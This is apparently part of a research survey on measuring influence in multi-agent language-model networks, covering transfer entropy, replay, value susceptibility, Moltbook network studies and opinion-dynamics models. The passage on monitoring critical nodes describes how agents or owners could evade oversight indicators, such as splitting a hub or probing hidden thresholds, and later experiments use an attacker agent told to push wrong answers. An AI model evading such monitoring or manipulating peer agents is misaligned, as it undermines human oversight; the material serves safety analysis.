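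Models give the same wrong answers partly because some wrong answers are tempting. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, accounted for this using 38 newer models and ten benchmarks. For each pair of models, they used the other 36 to estimate how tempting each question's wrong answers were. The pairs still matched more than expected, by about 0.14 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum. Differences in the meaning of the models' open-ended answers did little to predict which pairs would fail together. Differences in how the text was put together, measured with a file-compression program, predicted this better. The excess was 0.167 for the pairs most alike in this respect and 0.086 for the least alike.

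On specialised material, models' errors can overlap even more. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that failing models chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although for 98.4% of the questions at least one of the 15 answered correctly.

A shared mistake is much weaker evidence of copying when independent agents often make the same mistakes. Suppose an agent that copies another always reproduces its wrong answer. If independent agents gave the same wrong answer on a third of the questions they both got wrong, each match would triple the odds that one had copied the other. At a match rate of 60%, each match would multiply the odds by only 1.7, and at 87% by 1.15. Ten matches on unrelated questions would multiply the odds by about 59,000, 165 and 4 respectively. Before inferring influence,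 an analyst should run the same agents separately on the same tasks and measure how often they agree.

Similar people tend to form links, a pattern that sociologists call homophily. Shalizi and Thomas pointed out in 2011 that homophily can be mistaken for influence. Suppose half the agents on a forum have owners who like cryptocurrency, and each agent decides once whether to promote a new coin. The probability that an agent promotes it is 40% if its owner likes cryptocurrency and 10% otherwise, regardless of what other agents do. If 90% of links join agents of the same kind, an agent whose contact promoted the coin on Monday has a 32% chance of promoting it on Tuesday, compared with 23% for an agent whose contact did not. The gap looks like persuasion, but it arises entirely because similar agents are linked.

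Comparing only agents with the same kind of owner would remove the gap, but the analyst has to know which kind of owner each agent has. Agents are easier to study than people in this respect, because much of what makes two agents alike is written down in their model names, instructions and memory files. An operator can read these, but an outsider mostly can't.

### When influence comes only from a combination

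Hidden sources create false edges, but transfer entropy can also miss real ones. Suppose the search agent and the analyst agent each say yes or no at random, and the writer flags a contract for review whenever they disagree. Knowing either agent's answer alone leaves the chance of a flag at 50%, but knowing both determines whether the writer flags the contract. James, Barnett and Crutchfield (2015), in *Information Flows?*, show that under this rule, called exclusive-or, the transfer entropy from each source alone is zero, although the two together provide a full bit. A map built by testing one pair of agents at a time would therefore show no edge from either agent to the writer.

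Conditioning on the other source reveals the link but overcounts it. The search agent and the analyst agent each provide 1 bit given the other's answer, but there is only 1 bit to explain. That bit comes from the two agents jointly, and James and colleagues suggest drawing it as a single edge that joins all three participants.

Information that sources provide only in combination is called *synergy*. A method called partial information decomposition separates it from what each source provides uniquely and from what both provide redundantly:

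I(X₁, X₂ ; Y) = redundant + unique₁ + unique₂ + synergistic

The left-hand side is all the information the two sources together provide about Y. When team members read the same web page, most of this information may be redundant, in which case conditioning on one colleague hides another's contribution. James and colleagues point out that transfer entropy adds the unique and synergistic parts together, so we can't tell from its size alone which is present.

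*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) argues that anyone who describes a group of agents as more than the sum of its parts should support this with such a decomposition. However, redundancy has several definitions, and the choice among them changes the other quantities in the decomposition. Goodall and colleagues, for example, define redundancy as the smaller of the two sources' separate contributions. With this definition, they found 0.32 bits of synergy and 0.63 bits of redundancy per token between the two premises behind a claim in a student essay.

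In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) looked for synergy in groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents. Each agent names a whole number, and the ten numbers have to add up to a hidden target. The agents can't see one another's guesses and don't know the size of the group. After each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low. If they all react the same way, the total swings back and forth, so success depends on some reacting differently from others.

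Riedl ran 600 groups, split evenly among three prompts: plain instructions, instructions with a made-up personality for each agent, and personalities plus a request to think about what the others might do. Synergy was above chance with all three. The last prompt also led agents to settle into different, steadier roles, but did not make groups succeed significantly more often. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success by itself, but groups with more of both did better.

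I would be a mistake to use these tests to diagnose a single team.

 

In one of them, only about 3.5% of the groups passed the usual 5% threshold, fewer than expected by chance. The evidence became strong only when Riedl combined all the groups. The study also covers only one game, and its main measure of synergy covers only pairs. Still, it shows that agents can become coupled without exchanging messages, since the shared feedback was their only connection.

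### Null models and why drift breaks them

A transfer entropy estimate of 0.05 bits means little until the analyst knows what unconnected participants would score. The analyst estimates this with a null model, usually by shuffling the order of X's outputs, which destroys any real link to Y, and computing the transfer entropy again. After 200 shuffles, the analyst draws an edge from X to Y if no more than nine of the shuffled scores match or exceed the real one. Unconnected participants would pass this test by chance about 5% of the time.

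A 5% significance threshold is too lenient for testing every pair in a network. A team of five has 20 directed pairs, so a false edge is likely even if nobody influences anybody. Among 100 agents, there are 9,900 pairs and the test would produce about 500 false edges, so the analyst needs a much stricter threshold.

A shuffle should destroy the link in question and keep everything else. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), which tested whether GPT-4.1 and Claude models share wrong answers, could not assume that every wrong option was equally likely, because models favour certain positions in a list. Its shuffles therefore kept each model's own mix of wrong answers. (The models did appear to share some confident errors, but with only 46 questions the result is tentative.)

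The order of events is harder to preserve when shuffling. Suppose two agents, X and Y, work on separate projects and never interact. Each reports "done" in 10% of its messages in the first half of the record and 90% in the second. X's latest message helps predict Y's next one because it is a clue to which half of the record they are in. The transfer entropy from X to Y is therefore about 0.09 bits, even though there is no link between them. Shuffling X across the whole record removes the clue, so the shuffled scores fall to nearly zero and the real score looks significant. Shuffling X separately within each half keeps the clue in the shuffled data, which removes the false edge.

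Papadopoulos and Psannis (2026), in *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often the test finds false edges while agents are still learning. The agents learned two games by trial and error, acting mostly at random at first, then less so. For each game, the researchers formed 2,000 pairs of agents from separate runs. The paired agents had never interacted, so every edge the test found was false. A sound test would find an edge in about 5% of pairs.

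| Null model or remedy | False edges, social dilemma | False edges, coordination game |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the whole record | 100% | 99.95% |
| Shift one record in time | 100% | 98.2% |
| Discard the first two thirds, then shuffle | 3.05% | 11.8% |
| Shuffle within blocks of time | 5.25% | 5.50% |

Shuffling within blocks was the only one of these remedies that worked in both games. It also left real links detectable. When Papadopoulos and Psannis added artificial links of moderate strength in the social dilemma, block shuffling found 82.5% of them, while conditioning on training time found 58%. Ignoring small scores could not replace it, because a cut-off high enough to remove every false edge also removed about a fifth of the real ones. But with four learners playing the social dilemma together, block shuffling's false-edge rate rose to 9.8%, and none of the other remedies they compared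 brought the rate down to 5% either.

These learners were very simple, and most language-model agents do not retrain while they work, but the problem doesn't depend on learning. Papadopoulos and Psannis reproduced it with random sequences that drifted. An agent's output will often drift as its memory fills up or as the project moves from research to writing, so shuffling within blocks is a sensible default for language-model teams as well.

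### Replay

An analyst with access to the agents can avoid many of these problems by using replay, which means changing one participant's output, rerunning everything after it and comparing the results. Replay is possible because an agent, unlike a person, can start again from the same saved context.

One rerun is rarely enough because an agent can give different answers to the same input. Suppose the writer advises against renewing the contract in 14 of 20 runs with the false claim and in 5 of 20 without it. The estimated influence is 0.70 − 0.25 = 0.45, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.17 to 0.73. This is good evidence that the claim affects the advice, but the interval is too wide to show precisely how much. Reliably detecting a difference of 10 percentage points would take about 400 runs of each version.

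The analyst also has to decide whether to hold the other participants' messages fixed, which measures the direct effect of one participant on another, or let them respond, which measures the total effect, including influence passed through other participants. In the star-shaped supplier team, the search agent affects the person only through the coordinator, so it has a total effect but no direct effect.

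Replay can detect the exclusive-or that transfer entropy misses. If the analyst agent's answer stays fixed, changing the search agent's answer changes the writer's flag every time. However, the comparison has to pair each run with its replay. If the analyst agent gives a new random answer in every run, the writer flags half the contracts in both versions, so the averages match.

Redundancy can hide influence. If the writer has read the false claim in both a message and a shared file, removing only one changes nothing, and the analyst may wrongly conclude that neither had any influence. Removing them together as well as separately addresses this problem. Replay also needs a faithful copy of the original environment, because web pages change, providers update their models, and a rerun in the live environment could send real emails.

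### ValueFlow

In *ValueFlow*, Liu, Liu and Shen (2026) used controlled changes of this kind to measure how values spread among agents. They took 56 values, such as equality, wealth and respect for tradition, from an established psychological survey, and wrote ten yes-or-no questions for each. Another model scored the agents' answers from 0 (rejects the value) to 10 (endorses it). On a sample of 224 answers, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.83 with those of human raters.

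Liu and colleagues first tested one agent at a time. The agent read answers from five others, some of which had instructions to support or oppose a value strongly. By varying these instructions, they shifted the average score of what the agent read, *x̄*, and recorded the score of its own answer, *y*. They then fitted a straight line:

y = βx̄ + c

The slope β is the agent's susceptibility. At 0 the agent ignores the others, and at 1 its answer moves as far as theirs. The averages over all 56 values were:

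| Model | Mean susceptibility |
|---|---|
| Gemma3-27B | 0.61 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.56 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.45 |
| GPT-4o | 0.41 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.32 |

In the supplier example, each participant gave half its weight to the others, so its susceptibility was 0.5, which is within this range. But these are averages, and the slope varied widely between values. For Qwen3-8B, it was 1.05 for preserving one's public image and 0.28 for one of the more stable values. The slope also rose when the wording of the other agents' answers varied more, even if their average score stayed about the same.

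Some of this effect is deference to a confident tone. The agent's score moved over a range of 1.9 points when the other agents sounded confident but had no instructions about the value, compared with 6.1 points when they argued for or against it. The ranking of values was only moderately stable. Slopes measured with new questions had a rank correlation of 0.60 with the original slopes, so the slope for any single value is a rough guide.

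Their second measure, *system susceptibility*, covers the whole network. Liu and colleagues push one agent toward an extreme score and record how far the final outputs move, as a share of the intended push. If they try to push an agent from 4 to 10 and the final answer moves from 4 to 4.9, the system susceptibility is 0.9/6, or 0.15. The calculation ignores which way the outputs move, so random variation between runs can increase the measured susceptibility.

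The experiments covered six topologies, including a chain, a star and a tree. Pushing an agent had more effect when that agent was central or could reach more of the outputs, and less when it was also reading many other agents. Averages can be misleading here as well, because in 60 of the set-ups the most affected output moved, on average, 2.4 times as far as the mean.

Liu and colleagues then checked whether a simple formula could replace the experiment:

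predicted effect = β × R / (1 + d)

Here *R* is the share of outputs that the agent can reach, and *d* is the number of agents it reads. An agent with a susceptibility of 0.56 that reaches every output has a predicted effect of 0.56 if it reads no other agents and 0.11 if it reads four. Across 144 combinations of value, topology and position, the formula explained about 12% of the variance. It did fairly well in the mesh (a correlation of 0.67) and the chain (0.52), but the correlation was slightly negative in the star.

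Liu and colleagues attribute the rest to how the language models interact. That may be partly right, but the formula is also crude. It doesn't account for how many steps a push travels, though each step should weaken it, or for how many other agents the later readers listen to. The result is a good reason not to rely on this formula, but weaker evidence against network measures in general.

A more realistic test gave a very different result. A planner outlined an opinion piece, a drafter wrote it and a reviser polished it. When only the planner had instructions to favour a value, the outline scored 7 out of 7 for that value, and the final text scored 6.9 for one of the two values tested and 7 for the other. The drafter and the reviser did not correct the slant, probably because their job was to carry out the plan, whereas the agents in the main experiment had to form their own views. An agent's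 role may therefore matter as much as its model.

All five models date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, and the network experiments used only Qwen3-8B, a small model, so the susceptibilities should not be applied to current agents. But the procedure carries over easily, so an operator can repeat it with the models and roles in use.

### Choosing between records, replay and randomised trials

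The remaining option is a randomised trial, in which the system keeps running and chance decides who receives what. For each contract, a coin toss might determine whether the writer gets the search agent's notes. Hidden sources, shared models and likeness then affect contracts with and without the notes equally on average, because they can't affect the coin toss. Randomised trials are also the way to measure influence on people, who can't be reset and rerun.

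| Method | Best suited to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Records | Outside platforms, past events, large networks, live monitoring | Hidden causes can create or conceal edges |
| Replay | Agents that the analyst can restart from a saved state | The rerun may differ from the real setting |
| Randomised trial | People, and live systems that nobody can copy | Slow, and may withhold useful information |

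A trial underestimates influence if information leaks between groups, for example when the coordinator forwards the notes anyway and the writer sees them in both groups. Assigning whole teams instead of single messages reduces this problem but leaves fewer units to compare. A firm that renews 30 contracts a year will probably never have enough cases to detect a modest effect, so it would do better with replay.

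For a large network of agents, the methods work best together. Replaying all 9,900 pairs among 100 agents, with 20 runs of each version, would take almost 400,000 runs. Transfer entropy with block shuffling can narrow the pairs to a few dozen worth replaying. The analyst should also replay some randomly chosen pairs that scored near zero, since influence that works through an exclusive-or or comes from a redundant source would be among them.

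## Network measures and what they show

An analyst can summarise a map of contacts or of tested influence with a few standard measures. Some describe one participant, such as how many others it is linked to, and others describe the whole network, such as how cleanly it divides into groups. All of them are calculated from the links on the map, so they can't correct links that are wrong.

The five-member supplier team is small enough to work the measures out by hand. Suppose every link runs in both directions and all links count equally:

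| Measure | Star: coordinator | Star: each other member | Everyone linked: each member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Betweenness (out of 6 routes) | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Eigenvector centrality (relative) | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| PageRank | 0.48 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| Highest k-core | 1 | 1 | 4 |

### Measures of one participant

*Degree* is the number of links a participant has. In a directed network, in-degree counts incoming links and out-degree counts outgoing ones. Degree shows who interacts with the most others, but its meaning depends on which way the links point. In most studies of Moltbook, links run from commenter to author, so an account has a high in-degree if many agents commented on its posts and a high out-degree if it commented on the posts of many others.

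Degree can miss the participants that matter most. Suppose there are two supplier teams. Everyone is linked to everyone else on their own team, and the only link between the teams is between their coordinators. Each coordinator has five links, only one more than anyone else, but anything that passes between the teams must go through both coordinators.

*Betweenness* measures this by counting the shortest routes between other participants that pass through a given one. If a pair has several equally short routes, each counts as a fraction. In the two joined teams, each coordinator lies on 20 routes and everyone else on none. Betweenness helps to find bottlenecks, but only if the edges carry something. Price and colleagues computed it for their network, which links accounts that post in the same Moltbook community. The top account, CooperK_bot, scored twice as high as the second and five times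 as high as the third. They suggest that the top two accounts carry information between communities. But 88% of accounts posted in only one community, so an account could become a bridge by posting once in each of several, even if nobody read the posts.

*Eigenvector centrality* gives more credit for links to well-connected participants. Each participant's score is proportional to the sum of its neighbours' scores. In the star, a score of 2 for the coordinator and 1 for each other member fits this rule. The scores of the coordinator's neighbours add up to 4, and each other member's only neighbour has a score of 2, so the sum is always twice the participant's own score.

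A high score can come from a tight cluster of accounts that mostly deal with one another. Ting and colleagues found that most Moltbook agents score near zero and a few score highly. They conclude that this small elite drives what spreads on the platform, but the scores can't show that by themselves because they reflect only who has links to whom. The measure also fails in a one-way chain, where the first participant scores zero because it has no incoming edges, and each later participant scores zero because the one before it does.

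*PageRank*, which Google's founders devised to rank web pages, avoids this by giving everyone a minimum score:

PR(v) = 0.15/N + 0.85 × Σ PR(u)/out-degree(u)

Here *N* is the number of participants, and the sum covers every participant *u* with an edge to *v*. Each participant divides its score equally among those it points to, so a comment from an agent that comments on everyone adds little to the recipient's score. On Moltbook, an agent roughly has a high PageRank if its posts attract comments from agents whose own posts attract comments. Price and colleagues found a correlation of 0.80 between PageRank and in-degree, so PageRank adds little to a simple count.

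PageRank is also easy to inflate. The average Moltbook owner has 88 agents. If none of them has received a comment and they all comment on one account and no other, that account's score is about 11 times the average (0.15 + 0.85 × 88 × 0.15), even if nobody else reads it.

A *k-core* is what remains of a network after repeatedly removing every member with fewer than *k* links. It shows whether the network has a dense centre that would hold together if it lost a few members. When every member is linked to every other, the whole team is a 4-core. In the star, removing members with fewer than two links removes the four outer members first, and then the coordinator, which has no links left. An analyst using only k-cores would therefore rank the coordinator no higher than the writer.

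### Measures of the whole network

*Reciprocity*, the share of edges that have a return edge, indicates how much back-and-forth there is. It is 100% in both versions of the team. If the person never wrote back to the coordinator in the star, six of the remaining seven edges would be mutual, or 86%. Studies need to say whether they count edges or pairs. *Form Without Function* found 18,855 mutual pairs among about 1.15 million edges on Moltbook. It reports a reciprocity of 3.3% because each pair contains two edges, and dividing pairs by edges would have given half that.

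*Modularity* measures how well a proposed division into communities fits the network. It compares the share of edges that fall inside communities with the share expected if the same participants, with the same degrees, had linked up at random:

Q = Σ [ L/m − (D/2m)² ]

The sum runs over the communities, *m* is the total number of edges, *L* is the number of edges inside a community, and *D* is the sum of its members' degrees. The two joined teams have 21 edges, 10 of them inside each team, so treating each team as a community gives 2 × (10/21 − 1/4), or about 0.45. No division of the single team scores above zero in either topology.

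High modularity doesn't show that the communities mean anything to their members. Using the same twelve days of data, Price and colleagues got a modularity of 0.65 when they linked accounts that post in the same places and 0.30 when they linked accounts that comment on each other. Even a random network with few links can usually be divided in a way that scores well above zero, so the score has to be compared with that of a null model.

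The *spectral radius* is the largest eigenvalue, in absolute size, of the matrix of edges. An eigenvalue is a factor by which the matrix scales a pattern of scores without otherwise changing it. The star's spectral radius is 2, the factor in the eigenvector calculation. If everyone is linked to everyone else, the spectral radius is 4.

The largest eigenvalue of a network's adjacency matrix shows how fast something can multiply as it spreads. Suppose every participant forwards each message it receives to all its contacts. In a star, where a coordinator is linked to four others, one message at the coordinator becomes four, and all four then return to the coordinator. The number of messages quadruples every two rounds, which averages to doubling every round. If all five participants are linked to each other, it quadruples every round.

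These values depend on giving every link a weight of 1. In the earlier example of the false safety claim, the weights add up to 1 for each reader, so each reader averages its inputs. Averaging can't amplify anything, so the spectral radius is 1 in both topologies. A one-way chain has a spectral radius of 0 because it has no loop to amplify a claim, but a claim can still travel all the way down it, as the planner's slant did in Liu and colleagues' writing test.

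### Three studies of Moltbook

Three studies from early 2026 applied many of these measures to Moltbook. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (Hou and Ji) compared the forum with networks of people. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues) studied what agents discuss and how they interact. *Emergence of Fragility in LLM-Based Social Networks* (Sodano, Sciangula and colleagues) tested how easily the network breaks up.

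| | Hou and Ji | Li, Ma and colleagues | Sodano and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Data of 2 February | Data of 4 February | Published 25 March |
| Agents | 17,417 | 22,021 | 39,924 |
| Edges | 161,320 | 209,504 | About 576,000 |
| A reply to a comment links to | The commenter | The commenter | The post's author |

All three studies found that interactions are concentrated in a few accounts. In Hou and Ji's data, the top 10% of agents received almost half of all incoming interactions. Li, Ma and colleagues report a median degree of 5 and a maximum of 16,879. In Sodano and colleagues' data, the median account wrote one comment, while one account wrote 120,969, about 8% of all comments.

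The dense centre is also small. Li, Ma and colleagues found a 49-core of 140 agents, and Sodano and colleagues found a 102-core of 343, each under 1% of the network. The rise from 49 to 102 doesn't necessarily mean the centre became more tightly knit, because a growing dataset adds new links and keeps the old ones.

Of the three studies, only Hou and Ji's systematically compares the network with null models, which rewire the edges at random but keep every agent's degrees. Compared with the rewired networks, Moltbook had higher modularity, two agents linked to a third were more likely to be linked to each other, and hubs were more likely to connect to agents with few links. The existence of hubs is therefore not enough to explain these features. However, the share of agents in the largest connected group was about what the degrees alone would produce.

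Moltbook had an ordinary number of edges for its size but more closed triangles than nearly all the human networks it was compared with. The human figures come from earlier studies of systems as varied as Twitter, an online game and Wikipedia, so some of the difference may come from what each study counted as an edge. Hou and Ji also counted patterns among three agents in a random sample of 5,000, where closed triangles were rarer than in the rewired networks. This seems to conflict with their result for the full network, and the sampling may be responsible.

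Other disagreements probably come from how the researchers built their graphs. Li, Ma and colleagues found a reciprocity of 12.9%, or about 27,000 mutual edges. Price and colleagues, who could not collect replies to comments, found 1%. The platform had 19,580 replies at the time, only one for every 25 comments. Each could have completed at most one mutual pair, or two edges, so replies could still account for most of the gap.

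The two studies differ even more on how often two contacts of the same agent are linked to each other, at 54% and 2.6%. Li, Ma and colleagues got the higher figure by calculating this share for each agent and averaging the results, so an agent with two contacts counts as much as a hub with thousands. The lower figure pools all the pairs of contacts, most of which belong to hubs. If one account comments on nearly everyone, it is linked to most of each agent's other contacts, which raises the average. But few of its own contacts are linked to each other, which keeps the pooled figure low.

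The number of communities is the least stable result. Li, Ma and colleagues got 18 with one algorithm and 109 with another on the same network.

### Removing agents

To test robustness, Sodano and colleagues removed growing shares of the agents and measured how much of the largest connected group was left. They removed agents either at random, by highest in-degree (the most commented-on) or by highest out-degree (those that had commented on the most others).

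| Agents removed | Most that could remain | Random | Most commented-on | Most active commenters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 99% | 98% | 75% |
| 5% | 95% | 94% | 73% | 59% |
| 10% | 90% | 86% | 64% | 45% |
| 20% | 80% | 78% | 49% | 15% |

Removing agents at random disconnects few of the others, but removing the 1% with the highest out-degree, about 400 accounts, disconnects roughly a quarter of the network. The supplier team is similarly vulnerable when arranged as a star, because removing the coordinator isolates the other four members. When all five members are linked to one another, removing any one leaves the other four connected.

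Sodano and colleagues conclude that active commenters do more than popular authors to keep the forum connected. This is true of the graph, but it may have little bearing on how information spreads. An author whose only comments come from a few mass commenters drops out of the network when those commenters disappear. If the author never read the comments and the commenters never acted on the post, losing those links affects nobody.

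The test also ignores the direction of the edges. Without directions, 99.9% of agents belong to one connected group, but only 33.5% can all reach one another by following the edges' direction. Networks with very unequal degrees are generally robust to random losses and vulnerable to the loss of hubs, so this fragility is not specific to AI agents. Running the same removals on rewired networks with the same degrees would show whether Moltbook is more fragile than its degrees imply.

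### Monitoring for critical nodes

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind propose using such measures for oversight. They argue that artificial general intelligence, an AI system able to do any task that people routinely do, might first appear as a network of narrower agents that delegate work to one another. No test of a single agent would detect this. They want markets of AI agents to track interactions, dependencies and information flows continuously to identify critical nodes, concentrations of power and possible routes for collusion.

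Tomašev and colleagues also suggest looking for "intelligence cores", which are stable groups of agents that exchange a lot of information and may be able to do things their members can't. The search could start with k-cores or communities with few outside links, but density alone would flag any busy team. The researchers would therefore combine the graph with other signs, such as a sudden jump in the problems a group can solve, especially if the group is also accumulating resources. For the same reason, they say that measures of power from human social networks should account for each agent's tools and resources. An agent with one link and control of the payment system may matter more than one with a hundred links and no permissions.

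Publishing an indicator gives agents and their owners a reason to stay just below its threshold. Tomašev and colleagues raise this problem themselves, citing Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people treat it as a target. For example, the supplier team's owner could replace the coordinator with two linked copies, each serving two members. The highest degree in the team would fall from 4 to 3 and the spectral radius would stay at 2, although the owner would still control all six routes between the other members. Merging nodes with the same owner would restore the degree of 4, but this requires knowing who owns each agent, which is one reason to support Tomašev and colleagues' call for identifiers that tie every agent to a verified legal owner.

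The main proposed remedy is to keep the triggers hidden and change them over time, as financial auditors do. This would probably help, but agents could still find a hidden threshold by trial and error if crossing it brings a visible response. Secrecy would also make it harder for owners to contest a mistaken shutdown and for outsiders to check whether the monitoring works. A reasonable compromise might be to publish what the monitors look for but show the thresholds only to independent auditors.

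### Are central agents influential?

Monitoring critical nodes makes most sense if central agents are also influential. On Moltbook, the evidence for this is weak.

The account FinallyOffline ranked first for both out-degree and betweenness in Li, Ma and colleagues' data. Within a week of the forum's launch, it had commented on or replied to 16,766 different agents, an average of one new agent every 36 seconds or less. Only 113 agents had commented on or replied to it. According to its profile, Editor-in-Chief, which ranked second for out-degree, is the editorial voice of the same publication, so the two accounts may well have the same owner.

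FinallyOffline's high betweenness follows largely from its activity. The same pattern holds across the network, where betweenness had a correlation of 0.88 with out-degree but only 0.41 with in-degree. FinallyOffline would also dominate the spectral radius if Moltbook's links were treated as two-way. A network with two-way links and a hub with *d* contacts has a spectral radius of at least √*d*. In the star, for example, the coordinator has four contacts and the spectral radius is 2. FinallyOffline alone would push Moltbook's spectral radius to at least 129, whether or not anyone noticed its comments.

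Betweenness is also very concentrated. In *MoltGraph* (2026), a dataset of 11,874 Moltbook agents over 30 days, the top 1% held between 46% and 65% of all betweenness, depending on how the researchers drew the graph, but only 10% to 12% of all links. These agents could equally be powerful brokers or accounts that post everywhere.

Many agents seem to write without paying much attention to what they are answering. According to *Form Without Function*, half of the posts that received comments got the first one within 55 seconds, and 91% were by authors who never commented in their own threads. The speed is weak evidence, because a language model can read a post and answer it in a few seconds. Comments also shared very few words with the posts above them, which is stronger evidence, although the study gives the overlap as 0.69% in one place and 3.2% in another. Short comments can be relevant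 without repeating a post's words, so an analyst who repeats this test should also measure the overlap with randomly chosen posts.

Direct tests also found no evidence of influence. Li and colleagues found no influence on agents from the posts they had commented on. They then tested whether feedback changes what agents write. They split each agent's history into blocks of ten posts and checked whether the next block was closer in meaning to the posts that had scored best. It was no closer than when they shuffled the scores.

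They also found no lasting leaders by PageRank. Only a handful of agents stood out each day, and these changed from day to day. Price and colleagues rank eudaemon_0 first, as do Li, Ma and colleagues, but both rankings add up all the days in their data. Totals favour agents that arrived early. In Price and colleagues' data, the earliest quarter of posting accounts averaged 1,692 upvotes each, and the latest quarter averaged 1.9, partly because the earlier accounts had more time to collect them. A ranking by day or by hour is therefore a better guide to who could spread something now.

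Centrality matters more when participants have to respond to whatever reaches them. In simulations by Passaro, Flint and colleagues (*Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, 2026), unyielding agents could overturn a convention with a median of 3% of the population if they occupied the hubs, compared with 35% if they occupied the nodes with the fewest links. But in Liu and colleagues' experiments, position predicted only a little, even among agents that do read each other.

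An operator can check which situation applies by using replay on the ten most central agents and ten others chosen at random. If the central agents have no more effect than the others, the centrality ranking is a poor guide to whom to monitor. On a live platform, the operator could run a randomised trial, hiding a central account's posts from half of the agents and comparing what the two halves write next. The trial should do the same with some equally active accounts that have low centrality, or it may only show that agents who post more have more effect.

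## How few agents it takes to move a group

A single agent can move a whole team if it never changes its position and the others change theirs. How far they move depends on that agent's place in the network, how firmly the others hold their own views and how many of them there are. An analyst can calculate the effect of each factor with the Friedkin–Johnsen model, which Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published in 1990 to describe how people influence each other's opinions.

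### The Friedkin–Johnsen model

Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, apply the model to AI agents in this form:

b_i(t+1) = γ s_i + (1 − γ) α b_i(t) + (1 − γ)(1 − α) Σ w_ij b_j(t)

The left side is participant *i*'s opinion in the next round, on a scale from 0 to 1. The term γ*s_i* pulls it back towards *s_i*, the opinion *i* held before the discussion. The weight γ is the participant's stubbornness, which stays the same in every round. The middle term is inertia, where α is the weight on *i*'s opinion in the last round. The sum combines the opinions *i* hears from the others, where *w_ij* is the share of attention that *i* gives to *j*, and these shares add up to 1.

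If γ is 0 for everyone, this becomes the older DeGroot model, in which people just keep averaging. The earlier example of the five-member supplier team used this model, with α at one half. That is why a search agent that kept repeating its claim would eventually have brought everyone to 1, however large the team.

A little stubbornness changes this. Suppose the search agent never stops insisting that the supplier has lost its safety certificate, so its opinion stays at 1. The other four start at 0, with a stubbornness of 0.1 and no inertia, and weigh everyone they hear equally. If everyone is linked, each of the four gives a quarter of its attention to the search agent and the rest to three colleagues in the same position as itself. They settle at a common value *x*, where

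x = 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × (1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × x)

which gives *x* = 0.225/0.325, or 0.69.

In the star, the result depends on who is unyielding. If it is the coordinator, the others hear only the coordinator and go straight to 0.9 × 1 = 0.90. If it is the search agent, the coordinator's opinion *c* and the other outer members' opinion *l* satisfy *c* = 0.9 × (1/4 + 3/4 × *l*) and *l* = 0.9 × *c*. The coordinator then settles at 0.57 and the other three outer members, including the person, at 0.52.

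| Arrangement | Others settle at | Stubbornness at which the whole team averages 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Star, coordinator unyielding | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| Five members, all linked | 0.69 | 0.29 |
| Star, search agent unyielding | 0.57 (coordinator), 0.52 (rest) | 0.17 |
| Ten members, all linked | 0.50 | 0.12 |

The last column shows how much more stubborn the others would have to be to stop an unyielding coordinator from dominating the team. Adding members doesn't weaken the coordinator's influence. With 100 members all linked to one another, one unyielding member would bring the rest to only 0.08, but an unyielding hub in a star of any size holds everyone else at 0.90.

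For a less regular network, *Intransigence or compromise* (2026) gives the general solution:

y(∞) = (I − (I − Θ)W)⁻¹ Θ y(0)

Here *y*(0) lists the initial opinions, *W* is the table of weights, Θ has each participant's stubbornness on its diagonal, and *I* is the identity matrix. The product in front of *y*(0) gives how much each initial opinion contributes to each final one. In the fully linked team of five, the search agent contributes 69% of each colleague's final opinion. *Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts* (2026) accordingly treats a team as a weighted blend of its members' first answers.

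The spectral radius of (*I* − Θ)*W* determines how fast the team approaches its final value. It is 0.675 in the fully linked team, so the distance to the final value shrinks by about a third each round. In the star with an unyielding search agent it is 0.78, so an operator would have slightly longer to notice.

### How well real agents fit

Abedini and colleagues ran teams of four to eight agents, one of which had instructions to defend a randomly chosen wrong answer and rebut everyone else. The teams discussed multiple-choice questions for ten rounds, and in each round every agent reported how likely it thought each option was. Abedini and colleagues afterwards fitted the equation, which the agents never saw, to these reported beliefs. For six models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini, it explained 85% to 98% of the variance. When fitted only to the first seven rounds, it still explained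 77% to 97% of the variance in the last three.

That prediction test is fairly easy, though. Most discussions settle in fewer than ten rounds, so guessing that nothing changes after round 7 might also do well. Predicting a discussion using parameters from that same discussion is also very different from predicting a new team's behaviour from its map.

The effect of position is better evidence, because the model predicts the order of the topologies without fitting. Abedini and colleagues tested teams of six on questions they had answered correctly without an attacker. With an attacker at the hub of a star, 65% of the other agents switched from the right answer to a wrong one. The figure was 33% when all the agents were linked to each other and 24% when the attacker was an outer member of the star.

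The simpler DeGroot model does much worse. In *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026) had 20 Gemini 2.0 Flash agents debate topics such as Bitcoin and veganism for 80 rounds. Each agent's prompt set its starting position (for, neutral or against) and how much weight to give its own view. The DeGroot model predicts that the group will end at the average of the initial opinions, weighted by each agent's centrality. The agents did converge, but the prediction was off by about 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1. The predicted outcome ("for", "neutral" or "against") was correct 32% of the time, no better than guessing. Groups tended to turn against Bitcoin and in favour of veganism, even when most members had started on the other side.

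In these debates, the model predicted how fast the group would agree but not what it would agree on. It predicts that disagreement halves every ln 2 / (−ln |λ₂|) rounds, where λ₂ is the weight matrix's second-largest eigenvalue in absolute value, and the measured times were close to this. For the supplier team in the original example, the predicted halving time is one round in the star and about 0.7 rounds with everyone linked.

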